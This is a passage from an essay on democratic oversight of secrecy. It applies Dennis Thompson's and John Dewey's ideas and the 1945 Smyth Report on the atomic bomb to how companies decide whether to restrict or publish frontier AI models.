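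Thompson considered two ways of easing the conflict. Officials can keep a policy secret for a time and answer for it afterwards, or they can discuss the general kind of policy openly and hide only the particulars. He thought neither made secrecy legitimate unless citizens and their representatives could also publicly debate whether keeping the policy secret serves democratic purposes. For example, voters can decide whether police may carry out unannounced raids, under what conditions, and who will review them, without knowing where the next one will be.

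For AI, this means the public can debate the rules for closing a dangerous model without seeing the model. A legislature could openly decide which abilities justify a restriction, who tests for them, how long the restriction lasts and who hears appeals. The tests could stay confidential.

Current practice only partly meets Thompson's standard. People knew that Mythos Preview existed and why Anthropic had restricted it, and they argued about whether the restriction was right, but Anthropic made the decision before the debate and had no duty to respond to it. Models that developers use only internally are a harder case, because citizens cannot debate the secrecy of models they have never heard of. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the standard, because Congress is debating in public which reports would remain confidential.

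Thompson was writing about officials, whom voters can remove. A company owes the public less, and nobody expects it to debate every trade secret in public. By Dewey's definition of a public, though, a company can no longer keep a secret without public debate once it seriously affects many people outside the company.

### The Smyth Report

The best-known attempt to inform the public about a dangerous technology without enabling others to build it is the Smyth Report, which the US government released on 12 August 1945, six days after it destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the bomb project, wrote it at the request of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. The Smyth Report explained the physics of nuclear fission, the methods scientists had tried for producing the explosive material, and the organisation of the laboratories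 and factories. It left out the bomb's design and much of the chemistry and engineering that another country would have needed to copy the work.

Smyth gave a democratic reason for publishing. He wrote in the preface that responsibility for the nation's policy rested on its citizens, and that "they can discharge such responsibilities wisely only if they are informed." He did not expect the average citizen to understand the bomb, so he wrote for engineers and others with scientific training, who could explain it to everyone else. This division of labour was much like Dewey's. Groves also wanted publication to show the project's staff what they could now discuss and what they still had to keep secret.

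The report let Americans debate international control of atomic energy and whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme. Congress settled the second question in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set up a civilian commission and defined which information would stay restricted. This was the kind of public decision about secrecy that Thompson had in mind. The earlier decisions did not meet his condition, because the government had built and used the bomb before the public knew it existed, and a few officials chose what the report would reveal, with President Truman's approval.

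Publication also proved hard to reverse. American officials cut a sentence about a technical problem with reactors from a later edition, but Soviet readers had the first edition, and the Russian translation restored the sentence. The deletion may have drawn attention to it.

The comparison supports publishing what AI models can do while withholding some of the means of doing it. An Anthropic system card, for example, described how well a model attacked simulated networks without listing the flaws the model found. But AI differs in several respects.

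Smyth could explain something without giving readers the ability to do it, but anyone who has a model's weights has the working model. Citizens who can study its dangerous abilities through the weights can also use those abilities. The developer's only alternative is to withhold the weights and publish information about the model, in which case outsiders must trust whoever wrote that information.

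Building an atomic bomb required knowledge of physics, but also rare materials and enormous factories, which governments could watch for. Someone who has a model's weights needs only computers, which are easy to rent and have many innocent uses. An AI developer that explains too much could therefore do more harm than Smyth could have.

Readers of the Smyth Report in August 1945 already knew that the atomic bomb worked, but people who read an AI company's claims about an unreleased model may reasonably suspect exaggeration, so they need independent tests. The bomb was also a single finished project, whereas developers release new AI models every few months, so one official report would soon be out of date.

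For democracy, the most important difference between atomic secrets and AI secrets is who holds them. The atomic project belonged to a government that voters could replace, and Congress could rewrite the secrecy rules within a year. Private companies hold the secrets about frontier AI. Several of them compete with one another, and some are in countries whose citizens cannot vote out the government. A legislature can require its own companies to publish their reasons for opening or closing a model, but it cannot require this of a company abroad, which may publish weights that people everywhere can download.
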